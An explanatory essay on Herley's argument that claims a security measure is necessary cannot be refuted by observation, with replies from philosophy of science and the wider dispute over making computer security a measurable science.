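# Why claims that a security measure is necessary are hard to refute

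## The argument that no observation can show a security measure to be unnecessary

A security measure is anything that people do to prevent or limit deliberate harm: a lock on a door, a rule about passwords, a search at an airport gate. Measures take money, time and patience, so people who recommend one have to justify it, and very often they do so by claiming that nobody is secure without it. Cormac Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that no observation could show such a claim to be wrong. Herley works at Microsoft Research and takes most of his examples from computer security, but his argument doesn't depend on anything specific to computers. If the argument holds, new attacks can always lead people to add measures, and no amount of experience can refute the claim that those measures are necessary.

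Evidence can count against the claim that a password rule is sufficient for security, but not against the claim that it is necessary. Suppose a bank's website rejects any password that is shorter than eight characters or that lacks a capital letter, a lowercase letter or a special character. A customer who thinks the rule is pointless might point to a friend whose short, plain password has served him for years. The bank can reply that nobody has guessed it yet, and it can give the same reply in ten years. When Herley wrote the paper, he had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and he acknowledges that this doesn't show the password is secure. But if a thief guessed a password that followed the bank's rule, that single case would show that the rule doesn't guarantee safety.

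### Necessary, sufficient, falsifiable

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would disprove it. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, a review of what security researchers could learn from the philosophy of science, give "no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge" as an example of an unfalsifiable claim. Scotsmen who eat their porridge without sugar seem to support the claim, but one who adds sugar can't disprove it, because its defender can always say that he isn't a true Scotsman.

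Karl Popper held that a theory is not scientific if no conceivable event could refute it. *Practicing a Science of Security* (Spring, Moore and Pym, 2017) describes falsification as a simplistic test that rests on outdated ideas about science. But Herley needs only the more practical point that someone who holds a claim no evidence can contradict has no way of finding out that it is wrong, which is true even if Popper was mistaken about science in general.

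The argument also depends on the distinction between necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary for a result if the result never occurs without it, and sufficient if the result always follows from it. Petrol in the tank is necessary for a petrol car to run, but it isn't sufficient, since the battery may be flat. A *necessity claim* about a security measure is the claim that anything without the measure is not secure. A *sufficiency claim* is the claim that anything with the measure is secure against a stated attack.

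People can support claims like these by observing outcomes, meaning the harm that somebody actually suffers or avoids, or by deducing a property from assumptions. It is easy to mistake one for the other. Herley and van Oorschot give the example of the statement that a 128-bit encryption key is more secure than a 64-bit key, which seems obvious. If "more secure" just means "longer", the statement is true by definition but implies nothing about outcomes. The extra length makes no difference if attackers can easily guess both keys, if they can guess neither, or if they steal the key from the machine. To predict a difference in outcomes, we must also assume that some attackers can guess a 64-bit key but not a 128-bit one, which may well be true but doesn't follow from logic alone.

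### The proof

Let x stand for whatever protects an asset, such as the password on a bank account or the software on a laptop. Herley defines Y as the set of every possible x that will prevent bad outcomes. He doesn't define a bad outcome, and assumes only that people recognise one when it happens.

Herley's first claim is that observation can verify a prediction that something will happen, but can't refute it unless the prediction has a time limit. Suppose someone predicts that a thief will guess a certain password, and gives no date. A correct guess would verify the prediction, but even a decade without one wouldn't refute it, because a thief may still guess the password later.

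A break-in can therefore show that x is not in Y, but no observation can show that x is in Y, however many years pass without a break-in. Herley calls a set *untestable* if nobody can ever observe that something is a member of it. The set of passwords that nobody will ever guess is one example.

Now let X be the set of everything that has the measure, for instance all passwords with at least eight characters. The necessity claim is that Y lies wholly inside X:

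Y ⊂ X

To say that a security measure is necessary is to say that every secure system has it. A secure system without the measure would refute this claim, but a critic would have to observe that the system is secure, and nobody can observe that. So no observation can refute the claim. The same argument applies to any measure, even a rule that every password must contain the name of a saint.

The sufficiency claim reverses the sets, so that X ⊂ Y. Its counterexample is a member of X outside Y, something that had the measure and failed anyway, and failures are the only outcome people can observe. Herley's point is that people eventually discover when a measure is not enough, because someone is harmed, but they can go on believing indefinitely that an unnecessary measure is necessary.

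### Other definitions of security

Since the trouble comes from defining security by an endless future, it's natural to try a different definition. Herley works through the main candidates.

An organisation might draw up a list of design goals (the system encrypts its traffic, its passwords withstand so many guesses) and count a system as secure if it meets them all. Unlike Y, this set is testable, because inspectors can check whether a system meets the goals. But the organisation still has to say how the goals relate to harm. A successful attack that the goals don't cover can refute the claim that meeting them is sufficient, but no observation can refute the claim that meeting them is necessary, because that would again take a system that misses a goal and yet stays safe forever. Nor can the organisation credibly say that the goals are all it ever wanted. When a system meets every goal and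 is still broken into, the organisation usually adds a goal, which makes sense only if its aim was to avoid break-ins all along.

Writing the measure into the definition of security doesn't help either. Suppose a standards body defines a secure password as one longer than six characters. Herley divides the population into those who comply and those who don't, and argues that it doesn't follow from the definition alone that compliers fare better on average, or that even one of them does. The two groups could fare identically.

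Other writers replace "will" with "can" and call a system insecure if a bad outcome is possible. The computer scientist Fred Schneider, whom Herley quotes, has written that a secure system must defend against all possible attacks, including ones its defender doesn't know about. Impossible harm won't occur, so the set of systems for which harm is impossible, which Herley calls K, lies inside Y. But showing that every system in K has a measure doesn't show that every system in Y has it. Nor can anyone test whether a system belongs to K, since nobody can observe that something is impossible. Some authors treat K and Y as the same set, on the ground that attacks on computers cost so little that attackers will try whatever could work. That is an assumption about attackers' behaviour, and a year without harm could not refute it.

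The most serious candidate is mathematical proof, which cryptographers use to establish the security of codes. *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010) lists the usual ingredients: a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard, a stated class of attacks, and a theorem about any efficient attack of that class. Roughly, anyone who breaks the code in one of the stated ways has also solved the hard problem. The proof therefore covers only the stated class of attacks, and real attackers can use others. When the US standards agency NIST held a contest to choose a new encryption standard, one entry, a cipher called DFC, came with proofs of security against certain attacks under a particular mathematical model. NIST's *Status Report on the First Round* records that other researchers then applied attacks from outside the model to reduced versions of the cipher. DFC's designers conceded that provable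 security was "not a panacea outside its domain of applicability", but maintained that it added something to a new design.

It did add something, and proofs can add a great deal. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine, and its developers proved its core correct. *The HACMS program*, an account of a project to remove exploitable bugs by formal methods, describes John Regehr's 2011 report on testing C compilers with random programs. He found 325 bugs across the compilers. The ones in CompCert were in a front end that the proof didn't cover and in the proof's model of the hardware. About six years of processor time spent testing the part that the proof covered turned up none of the errors that Regehr had found in every other compiler.

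So once a system has a proof, doubt falls mainly on the proof's assumptions, which experience can then correct. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) bases an approach on this, using each successful attack on a verified system as a counterexample that brings the formal model closer to the real system. Herley disputes none of this, but these corrections can only show that a proof must cover more. For example, Regehr's tests could show where CompCert's proof covered too little, but no run of them could show that it covered more than its users needed.

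Herley traces this to two sorts of assumption in security proofs. The first is about what attackers cannot do, such as solve a certain mathematical problem in a reasonable time. If it is wrong, a successful attack will reveal the error. The second is about what attackers can do, such as get hold of the file in which a website keeps its scrambled passwords. No observation can show that this sort is wrong, because an attacker who hasn't stolen the file may simply not have stolen it yet. Designers can use the first sort to prove that a measure is sufficient, but they need the second to prove that it is necessary. A proof of necessity is therefore possible, but it rests on a premise that no observation can refute, and it adds nothing that the premise didn't already contain.

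The method can still be useful when people want to show that a measure is sufficient. For example, Diffie-Hellman key exchange lets two strangers agree on a secret over an open line. It is provably secure if a certain problem is hard, and nobody claims that it is the only way to share a secret.

### How a sufficient measure comes to look necessary

Necessity claims are common even though they are hard to support. According to Herley, most of them begin as good sufficiency claims. Someone discovers an attack and a measure that stops it. Every break-in among people without the measure then seems to confirm both that the measure protects and that going without it is fatal. But evidence can contradict only the claim that the measure protects, so a defender who moves from "this measure is sufficient" to "this measure is necessary" makes a bolder claim with no extra risk of being proved wrong.

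The argument commits the fallacy of denying the antecedent. People who defend against an attack are safe from it, but it doesn't follow that people who don't defend against it will fall victim. In *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, a set of lecture slides, Herley (2016) gives the example of using one password on several accounts. He agrees that this is a real route for attackers, that bad things happen because of it, and that people would eliminate the risk by never reusing a password. But he says it doesn't follow that people should never reuse one. Many readers will resist that, because the three claims he accepts feel like an argument for never reusing a password. Those claims leave out whether the attack will reach a particular person, what else might stop it, and how much effort it would take to avoid reuse.

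One such mistake may only waste effort, but several together can create demands that are impossible to meet. Suppose a shopkeeper worries about burglars who come in by the back door at night and robbers who trap the staff inside by day. Bricking up the back door is sufficient to stop those burglars, and a back door that opens from the inside at a push is sufficient to keep the staff from being trapped. A shopkeeper who understands that each measure is sufficient but not necessary will pick one and look for another way to handle the other threat. But if an adviser has declared both measures necessary, no shop can comply.

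In terms of sets, conditions that are truly necessary each contain Y, so their overlap contains Y too, and anything secure satisfies all of them. Merely sufficient conditions may not overlap at all, because each only has to lie inside the set of things that are safe from one attack. Herley's real example is the advice to keep a separate strong password for every account. Nobody with 100 accounts could remember that many. He adds that the error is hard for those making it to notice, because people assume that whatever is necessary must be possible. An adviser who believes each rule is necessary therefore has little reason to check whether anyone can follow all of them.

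### Claims that a measure helps

Few practitioners would defend the view that a system is either secure or not. Most would say that a given measure makes things better. Call this an *improvement claim*: security is better with the measure than without it,

Security(with X) > Security(without X)

This looks much easier to test. A study can compare rates of fraud or hijacked accounts, for example, between people who use the measure and people who don't. If the users fare better, the claim stands, and if they fare worse, the measure does harm. The difficult case is a *null result*, where the comparison finds no significant difference between the groups.

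Herley gives three reasons why a null result need not refute the claim. First, the measure may be a back-up that matters only after the main defence has failed. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same voyage unless the ship sinks, but nobody concludes that lifeboats are useless. Second, attackers may have switched to an easier method. Reading a password over someone's shoulder takes more work than guessing it or recording keystrokes, so protection against onlookers may make no visible difference today and still matter if the easier methods stop working. Third, the attack may be so rare that a comparison of ordinary size couldn't detect an effect.

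All three reasons are good, but if someone defending a measure can always appeal to one of them, no measurement will ever persuade anyone that the measure does nothing. Better outcomes will confirm the claim that it improves security, and equal outcomes won't count against it. Substituting something measurable for security doesn't solve this. An engineer can define a password's strength as the number of guesses it withstands, then verify with cracking software that one password is stronger than another. The result is true, and it would matter if an attacker tried that many guesses, but the prediction that one eventually will has no date by which it must come true.

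Herley's repair is to make the defender state the conditions under which the measure should produce a visible difference. The claim then takes this form:

Outcome(with X, when C holds) > Outcome(without X, when C holds)

A claim that a security measure is necessary when condition C holds can be refuted by a comparison in which C holds and outcomes are the same with and without the measure. The claim that ships need lifeboats when they sink easily passes this test, since lifeboats make an obvious difference on a sinking ship. Finding no difference among ships that stayed afloat does not test the claim, because its condition was not met.

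Password masking is the practice of showing dots on the screen in place of the characters a user types. According to Herley's slides, the security writer Bruce Schneier took one side of the argument over masking on 26 June 2009, then wrote on 3 July, after a ferocious quarrel online, that he had probably been wrong. Experts couldn't settle whether this simple, familiar measure helps, partly, Herley suggests, because nobody had spelled out when it should. It isn't hard to write a conditional claim, such as that among people who log in where strangers can see their screens, those with masked passwords lose fewer accounts than those without. The merit of this claim is that it could turn out to be false.

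The condition has to be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" won't do, because after any null result the defender can say that the attackers in the study lacked motivation. The main forms that a justification can take, with what would refute each of them, are these:

| Form of the claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| If you don't do X, you are not secure | Nothing |
| If you don't do X, a bad outcome will occur | Nothing, unless the claim has a time limit |
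| If you don't do X, a bad outcome can occur | Nothing; it is true of any harm that X alone would rule out |
| When C holds, people who do X suffer measurably less harm than people who don't | A comparison under C that finds no difference |

On Herley's view, a measure that is only called a "best practice" or a "recommendation" does not belong in the table, because a bare recommendation makes no claim about what happens to people who ignore it.

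Even after this repair, a conditional claim about lifeboats doesn't establish how often ships sink, and a measure that works very well under a condition that almost never arises may still be a poor use of money. Herley acknowledges this when he calls the size of the improvement only one input to a sensible decision about costs and benefits. But people can at least observe how often the condition arises.

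### Time limits, substitutes and budgets

The proof rules out less than its boldest summaries suggest. For one thing, Herley's first claim makes an exception for predictions with a date, which can be falsified. "Somebody will guess this password within a year" is false if the year passes and nobody has. Similarly, Y can be replaced with the set of things that escape harm for, say, fifteen years. After fifteen years, anyone can check what belongs to that set, and one survivor without the measure refutes the claim that the measure was necessary for lasting that long. Herley's own password, which lasted that long, refutes the claim that every six-character lowercase password at a retailer is compromised within fifteen years.

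Few people make a claim that strong. The sensible version is that more accounts with weak passwords will be compromised within the period, but that is a claim about improvement, so it raises the same problems with null results. Even with a time limit, a defender of the claim can still argue that the measure is necessary, because an account that has survived until today could be attacked tomorrow. Years without an attack may be probabilistic evidence against the claim, but they don't refute it.

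Still, attaching a date to a claim suits security rather well. In *Towards a Science of Trust*, Pavlovic (2015) borrows the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that experiment can prove a theory wrong but never right. He applies it to security, where tests can prove that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, and concludes that every security claim has a lifetime. Pavlovic has guarantees of protection in mind, but there seems to be no reason why a claim that a measure is necessary should last longer than a claim that it is enough. A date would at least give somebody an occasion to review the claim.

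The argument has another gap when both sides of a dispute share an assumption. Herley considers random passwords of more than 40 characters. Nobody can observe that they are safe from guessing, but most people would grant that they are. Herley is right that this agreement doesn't help refute a necessity claim by observation, but his own reasoning shows that it can help in another way. To be consistent, anyone who grants that a random string of 41 letters is secure must give up the rule that a secure password must contain a digit.

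A reader made a similar point in the comments on *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Schneier's (2016) blog post about the paper. The reader argued that one can make the case against a measure by building an alternative that does the same job at a lower cost, and that some of what the alternative does can be proved mathematically. Herley replied that proving a system has a property is different from checking whether the system needed it. Both have a point. The alternative displaces the old measure only for people who accept that the alternative is good enough, but that is a sufficiency claim, and attackers test sufficiency claims every day. A critic who can't show that a measure is unnecessary may still be able to offer a replacement that has survived serious attempts to break it, and in practice that may be the better argument.

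Herley concludes that waste is inevitable and cumulative unless the process for accepting measures is free of errors. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) applies this to removing measures. Decision makers readily believe that an extra measure adds security, but when someone proposes to drop one, nobody can falsify the objection that the remaining measures protect less well. Removing a measure therefore meets much more resistance than adding one, and measures that no longer serve a purpose stay in place.

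The argument persuasively describes a pressure to keep security measures, but it doesn't follow that none is ever dropped. Schneier called Herley's thesis "both true and not true". He thought it was true of ciphers and airport searches, where it's easier to demand one more precaution than to argue against it. But he thought it wasn't entirely true, because people can estimate what measures cost and achieve and can compare them, even if the comparison is often more art than science. He also noted that requirements keep growing when nothing, such as a budget, constrains them. Another reader gave an example of a precaution that had been relaxed. When self-spreading worms were common, companies made almost overnight repairs to the flaws that worms exploit. Once criminals had turned from seeking attention to making money and worms had become scarce, companies repaired the same kind of flaw on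 their ordinary schedule. They stopped the overnight repairs because these were no longer worth the trouble, not because anyone had refuted the claim that they were necessary.

Herley accepted that cost-effectiveness is open to discussion and said there should be much more of it. He worried that a finding of no benefit could never count against a measure if someone may always reply that a sufficiently motivated attacker makes it necessary. He also pointed out that some errors matter more than others. An unnecessary property that engineers verify once is a small loss, while an unnecessary chore for two billion users is a large and recurring one.

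Herley also made a stronger claim in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, the abstract of an August 2016 conference talk. He attributed the security field's slow progress to this failure of self-correction, since bad ideas persist and use up resources that better measures need. The proof doesn't establish this causal claim. In an IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), he offered the history of password advice as evidence. Experts made many mistakes, as was to be expected, but he said they could have avoided taking decades to discover them. This one history makes the claim plausible but doesn't show that unfalsifiable reasoning, rather than bad incentives or the difficulty of the work, held back the whole field.

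### The burden of proof

An unfalsifiable claim may be true. Herley grants that the password advice he criticises could have value, but complains that nobody gets any feedback on whether it is working. The opposite claim is no easier to establish. "This measure is not necessary" means that something is secure without it. To verify that, its supporter would have to point to an example, which the critic of a necessity claim was also unable to do. Since observation can't settle the matter for either side, the argument shifts to who should have to prove their case and what everyone should do until then.

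Herley would put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the measure. Scientists normally start from the null hypothesis, the assumption that a treatment has no effect, and abandon it when the evidence tells against it. Necessity claims reverse this, so the measure is assumed to be necessary and doubters have to produce evidence that can't exist. Herley's objection rests more on limited budgets than on scientific convention. No budget can cover every measure that somebody could call necessary, and unfalsifiable claims provide no effect sizes by which to rank them. People can then only judge whose assumptions sound more plausible, and their judgements differ. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who disagreed widely about which advice to ordinary users mattered most.

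He also questions whether his own profession is consistent. Officials have defended mass surveillance, and secret ways to access encrypted messages, as necessary to stop crime and terrorism. Those claims have the same logical form as the rule about eight characters. A security expert who accepts the rule without evidence but rejects the surveillance needs a reason other than falsifiability for treating them differently.

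The case for the other side is strongest where failure would be irreversible. Getting evidence from outcomes means letting some people go without the measure and seeing what happens to them. That may be tolerable when the danger is a stolen password. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argues in *Existential Risks* that trial and error is unworkable for dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its prospects, such as engineered diseases and badly programmed machine intelligence, because there is no opportunity to learn from the error. People have to anticipate such threats and accept the sacrifices needed to prevent them before anything has gone wrong. Someone who took this view of a measure would object that the contradicting evidence Herley demands could be gathered only by risking the catastrophe.

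In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom made the argument more general. He holds that if people can't presently know that something is safe, it is risky for the purpose of making decisions. An empty cave is unsafe for someone who can't tell whether a hungry lion lives there. Nor is a risk negligible just because it is hard to measure. He also warns against trusting an analysis that finds a disaster to be extremely improbable, since the analysis itself may be mistaken. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an expert puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the expert's reasoning is seriously flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a hundred. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten thousand times the expert's figure. This is a reason to be cautious about even careful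 arguments for dropping a measure against a catastrophe.

Bostrom writes that it's rational to stay out of the cave if the expected harm of going in outweighs the expected benefit, so the cautious side doesn't win automatically. In a footnote to the 2002 paper, he remarks that versions of the precautionary principle that try to settle where the burden of proof lies can easily become "unreasonably simplistic". Herley and van Oorschot reach a similar position from the opposite direction, suggesting that the sensible aim is to minimise the sum of the risk and the cost of defending against it. Both positions allow a measure whose value nobody has demonstrated if the stakes are high, the measure is cheap and there is some reason to think it would work.

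A possible catastrophe justifies greater sacrifices for a measure that has a fair chance of preventing it, but the size of the stakes can't show that a measure has that chance. The same argument from the stakes supports every proposed measure equally, including useless ones and pairs that can't both be carried out. Bostrom's doubt about reassuring analyses applies just as well to an analysis which concludes that a particular precaution will help.

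The argument from catastrophe does rule out waiting for outcomes, but critics can still ask proponents to state the conditions in which their measure should make a difference, and may be able to test parts of the resulting claim at a smaller scale. Shipbuilders don't need a shipwreck to test whether a fully loaded lifeboat floats. Bostrom observes that people have experienced milder versions of some existential risks, such as impacts by smaller meteors, which helps them quantify the larger risk. He adds that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

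## The dispute over whether security can be measured and studied as a science

When Herley published his argument in 2016, the US government had been paying researchers for about eight years to make computer security more scientific. Among other things, the officials behind this effort wanted a way to tell how secure a system is. If anyone had found one, people could have compared systems with and without a given security measure, and would have had much less reason to argue about necessity in the abstract.

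### Laws or evidence

The effort to study security as a science goes back to a research network that Brad Martin of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, started in 2008. According to the textbook *Security Science (SecSci)* (Pavlovic and Seidel, 2025), a member of the agency's science board had allegedly asked why communications security rested on a science while cybersecurity was a contest to hire more hackers. At the time, expert committees would repeatedly spend years analysing a protocol (the rules by which computers exchange messages), agree that it was secure and make it a standard, and then somebody would break it once it was in use. In most cases, the proofs of security and insecurity were both logically sound, because the attack exploited something that the committee's model had left out.

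The US Department of Defense asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, whether cybersecurity could or should become a science and, if not, what the field could still learn from how scientists work. In its request, which Spring and colleagues quote, the department complained that the security attributes of the internet were often vague or unmeasurable, and that it was difficult to tell whether a change to the infrastructure had made things more or less secure, let alone by how much.

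JASON replied in a November 2010 report that cybersecurity has no intrinsic laws of nature, since people built the whole environment and keep changing it. The advisers also concluded that nobody can definitively measure a level of security, because metrics can't account for kinds of attack that nobody has observed. Herley later based his proof on a similar asymmetry. But the advisers didn't consider the field hopeless. They pointed out that some sciences rely on observation without experiments, and they recommended a common vocabulary, mathematical checking of programs, and experiment reports complete enough for others to repeat the work.

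The NSA more ambitiously defined security science as "a body of knowledge containing laws, axioms and provable theories" about some aspect of system security, and it wanted results that would hold across systems and attacks. A 2011 US government research plan aimed to develop a body of laws that apply in real-world settings within ten years. Six years later, Herley and van Oorschot reviewed what the programmes had produced, including special issues of an NSA magazine, a series of workshops and a prize for the best paper. They found no agreement on what a science of security would be. Dan Geer, one of the prize's judges, had said that the judges also disagreed. Some cared most about reproducible methods, while others hoped for something like a physicist's unified theory.

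Britain's Research Institute in Science of Cyber Security (RISCS) opened in 2012 with money from a research council, the business department and the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its stated purpose was to collect evidence of how much a particular method reduces risk and what the method costs, including continuing costs such as lost productivity. It wanted security to be based on evidence rather than established practice, as medicine had come to be. Its aims did not include finding scientific laws. Doctors can compare two treatments without a law of health, and the institute hoped organisations could compare security measures in the same way.

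This is the more useful programme for anyone who doubts that a measure is needed, because it examines effects and costs. However, Spring and colleagues object that the institute's statement gives little guidance on how to gather or weigh evidence. Choosing what to count is also a problem. Hospitals can count deaths, but a 2009 survey by Verendel, cited by Herley and van Oorschot, found little support for the assumption that numbers can represent security correctly. Researchers had proposed many ways to quantify security but had seldom checked them against data, and they had borrowed many of their assumptions from other fields.

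### The survey of 2017

Herley and van Oorschot argued that security researchers were repeating mistakes that other sciences had learned to avoid. The most basic was confusing deductive claims, which follow with certainty from axioms, with empirical claims, which observation can overturn. They quoted the cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk, who wrote that there can be no empirical evidence for the security of a design, and that the only way to show that attacks are infeasible is to reason in a formal mathematical model. They agreed that there can be no such evidence, but replied that formal reasoning can't show that attacks are infeasible either, because a proof is about a mathematical object rather than the machine that attackers target.

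They illustrate this with an attack on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers over an open network. Researchers had proved a variant of SSH secure, but others then recovered small pieces of the encrypted text by sending fragments to a machine and watching how it responded to errors. The proof contained no mistake, but its model left out the different ways real programs report different errors.

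The same confusion can make a measure look valuable by definition, as with the 128-bit key that counts as "more secure" only because it is longer. Herley and van Oorschot add the example of the claim that a system with a password is more secure than one without. If this claim is defended by logic alone, it means only that a password stops the people whom a password stops. The same reasoning could justify putting every computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Such truisms don't help an organisation decide which measures to fund.

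The survey also criticises researchers for trusting models because their assumptions seem reasonable. Newton's formula for falling bodies ignores air resistance, and people know from watching things fall that this works for a brick but not for a feather. Security researchers often have no such check. For example, many studies of how people handle security recruit participants through a website that pays them for small tasks, and assume that these people behave like ordinary users. Herley and van Oorschot knew of one paper that tested this assumption, with mixed results, and far more that took it for granted. They also cite the long history of password composition rules as a case of advice that rested on an untested prediction.

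Their third complaint is Herley's own, that people justify many measures with claims that nothing could refute. They trace some of these claims to the many papers that demonstrate a new attack. A demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not whether everyone should defend against it, or only some people, or only in some circumstances. If the paper doesn't address that question, readers tend to conclude for themselves that a defence is now required, so a necessity claim can become established without anyone having stated it.

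Getting researchers to be more explicit is difficult. The organisers of one workshop tried for three years to get contributors to state their hypotheses, with almost no effect. They found that they could not enforce the rule and still get papers.

### Whether an adversary makes security special

Some practitioners reply that scientific standards don't suit a field with thinking opponents. Attackers adapt to new defences, whereas storms don't change in response to better bridges. Technology also changes so quickly that a finding about one company's browser may not apply to its rival's, or to the same browser a month later.

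Herley and van Oorschot answer that no definition of science requires a subject to be free of adversaries. Researchers study disease even though pathogens evolve resistance to drugs, and astronomy is a science even though astronomers can't move planets to see what happens. Anyone who wants to exempt security from scientific standards has to explain why the field can do without consistency and the correction of errors, or propose a better way to find things out.

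This is a convincing reply to the demand for an exemption, but it slightly underestimates the adversary. Bacteria can't respond to the published results of a drug trial, but a criminal may well read a report that companies have stopped checking for something. Pavlovic and Seidel contrast scientists, who choose explanations that are easy to test, with deceivers, who choose ones that are hard to disprove. A finding that some measure makes no difference may therefore stop being true because people acted on it. That is a good reason to repeat the comparison after dropping the measure, but not to skip the comparison, since a finding that the measure works can go out of date in the same way.

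### The reply from the philosophy of science

Spring and colleagues agree with much of the survey's practical advice but think it rests on a philosophy of science that philosophers have abandoned. They trace the demand for falsifiable statements and universal laws to logical empiricism, a movement that developed in Vienna between the world wars and tried to base science on logic and observation. By about 1970, its critics had transformed it. Thomas Kuhn, for instance, argued in 1962 that scientists work from model examples of good research rather than from sets of logical sentences. On this view, security is already a science, and the useful question is why its results are so unsatisfactory.

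They object that falsification is a poor guide to doing research. An observation can refute a statement outright only if the statement is precise enough to be plainly true or false in a well-defined model. Most useful statements in biology and sociology aren't that precise. Even physicists have to infer that lead melts at 327°C by applying statistics to many thermometer readings, all of them slightly off. When one reading disagrees, they suspect the thermometer or the purity of the lead before they suspect the theory. Popper's rule doesn't cover how to take good readings, which is most of the work.

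The two sides are closer on falsifiability than the tone of their exchange suggests. In an appendix, Herley and van Oorschot concede that a claim can be very hard to refute cleanly, and that a falsifiable claim can still be silly. For example, a fossil rabbit in Precambrian rock would count against the theory of evolution only if geologists had dated the rock correctly and understood how fossils form. And "All ravens are black and the Loch Ness monster exists" is falsifiable, because a white raven would refute it. Herley and van Oorschot still treat falsifiability as a minimum requirement, largely because leading scientists do.

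Spring and colleagues propose replacing experiments as the standard of evidence with *structured observation*, which means any observation that follows a sound method. The term covers randomised trials, but also case studies and natural experiments, in which circumstances rather than researchers sort people into groups. Some sciences need methods other than experiments because researchers can't reproduce the events they study, such as hurricanes or the extinction of the dinosaurs. Trials also depend on other kinds of evidence, because researchers need some idea of how a treatment works before they can decide what trial to run, and further evidence before they apply the result to people outside the trial.

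The paper applies the same reasoning to the complaint that security results can't be reproduced. It distinguishes eight senses of the word and argues that no science manages all of them at once. An intrusion detection rule, for example, raises an alarm when network traffic matches a certain pattern. An analyst can play a recording of the traffic through the same equipment twice and see whether the alarm sounds both times. She can also rewrite the rule for different software, or check whether other systems detect the same attack. To address rapid change, the paper describes an automated experiment that runs a piece of malicious software in isolation, records which internet addresses it contacts, and sends those addresses to other networks to block. All this can take fifteen minutes, which matters because the result may not be useful for long.

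They replace laws with explanation by mechanism. A law in the old sense is a statement of the form "if this, then that" which is true everywhere and always. A mechanism is a set of parts whose activities and interactions, organised in a certain way, produce the thing to be explained. Biologists explain a great deal this way without appealing to universal laws. To test such an explanation, someone changes one of the parts and checks whether the outcome changes as the explanation predicts. Investigators of break-ins already use mechanisms in their explanations. They may know that an attacker got code to run on a machine but not how. They then fill the gap with a familiar mechanism, such as a web page that installs software on visitors' computers, and look for the particular sites involved so that they can block them.

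### What evidence about a mechanism can show about need

This is a strong answer to the charge that security research is unscientific. A field can be scientific without having laws if it investigates break-ins in this way, tests its tools and compares how users behave. But Herley's argument about necessity depends on the fact that nobody can observe that a system is secure, not on whether the research is scientific. Spring and colleagues offer no way to observe security.

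Their account does help with narrower claims. Suppose a company says that it must filter its staff's web browsing because malicious pages install software on visitors' computers. An investigator who understands the mechanism can list the steps: an employee visits the page, the page exploits a flaw in the browser, the software runs, and it contacts the attacker. Interrupting any one of these steps stops that form of the attack, and repairing the browser flaw does so without a filter. So evidence about the mechanism can refute the claim that only a filter stops this attack. It can also show that a measure is irrelevant. For example, a longer cryptographic key doesn't help when thieves copy the key from the machine.

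The company can easily fall back on the claim that the filter is needed for other attacks, perhaps ones that nobody has discovered. An account of one attack's mechanism is no evidence about mechanisms that nobody has described, and it doesn't show how often that attack happens. Replaying recorded traffic can establish that an alarm works, but not whether anyone will send such traffic again.

A measure may work as intended in a laboratory and still not change behaviour in practice. Spring and colleagues mention a meter that showed people how strong their new password was. It led people to choose better passwords in the laboratory but had no discernible effect in a longer field study, where the password protected a low-value account.

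A better way to use their criticism against the necessity argument is to say that if outright refutation is rare even in physics, it seems unfair to demand it from someone who doubts a security measure. Doctors give up a treatment when the evidence against it is strong enough, and security staff could do the same with a measure. This is a fair point, and it also applies to Herley's own repair. A comparison that finds no difference under condition C refutes the claim only if C held and the study was large enough to detect an effect. Defenders of the measure can dispute both, so in practice the result only changes how confident people are in the claim.

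Evidence can only shift confidence in a claim if the claim makes some observations more likely than others. *Towards a Science of Trust* gives a toy example in which a trustworthy system behaves acceptably 98% of the time, is slow 1% of the time, blocks a request 0.5% of the time, and crashes 0.5% of the time. An observer stops trusting the system after seeing any event with a probability below 1%, so one crash is enough to reject the claim that the system is trustworthy, but one slow response is not. Observations can therefore count against the claim, although the observer will sometimes be wrong to reject it, because even a trustworthy system blocks a request or crashes 1% of the time.

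The claim "Without this measure you are not secure" gives no probabilities, so no outcome would be improbable if it were true. Its defender could supply some. Suppose he says, to use an invented figure, that attackers have a 20% chance each year of breaking into an account with a short, plain password, independently of other years. The chance that such an account survives fifteen years is then 0.8^15, or about 3.5%. Herley's own password did survive that long, which would count heavily against the figure, but it is a poor sample because it is a single account that he picked because it had survived. A random sample of accounts would be a proper test. The necessity claim would then be a claim about rates, which is what RISCS asked for.

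The philosophers' reply rightly lowers the standard of proof that a doubter has to meet, but the doubter still needs a claim with some testable content.

### Why guarantees expire

The 2015 paper's conclusion that every security claim has a lifetime extends what cryptographers already take for granted about keys. Pavlovic and Seidel develop the idea in their textbook, where they treat a security claim as a scientific theory rather than a mathematical theorem. A theory holds only until an observation overturns it, as the orbit of Mercury overturned Newton's account of gravity, whereas a theorem holds as long as people accept its axioms. A security claim always depends on descriptions of the system and the attacker, either of which may need to change. According to Pavlovic and Seidel, the NSA's research network never took up this idea because its leaders maintained that the formal models they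 had studied in the 1980s were already the science of security.

The textbook also argues that the people who sell protection are often the customer's only source of information about the danger. A rational seller would charge slightly less than the customer stands to lose to attackers, but the estimate of that loss also comes from the seller. The textbook bases this on reasoning about incentives and gives no data on how often it happens. If this reasoning is right, someone other than the seller needs to check even claims that include numbers.

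Marcel Böhme's *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* explains why security guarantees fail. His nine reasons fall into three groups: people can't fully say what distinguishes a secure system from an insecure one, they always reason about a simplified model of the system, and the system exists among people with other priorities.

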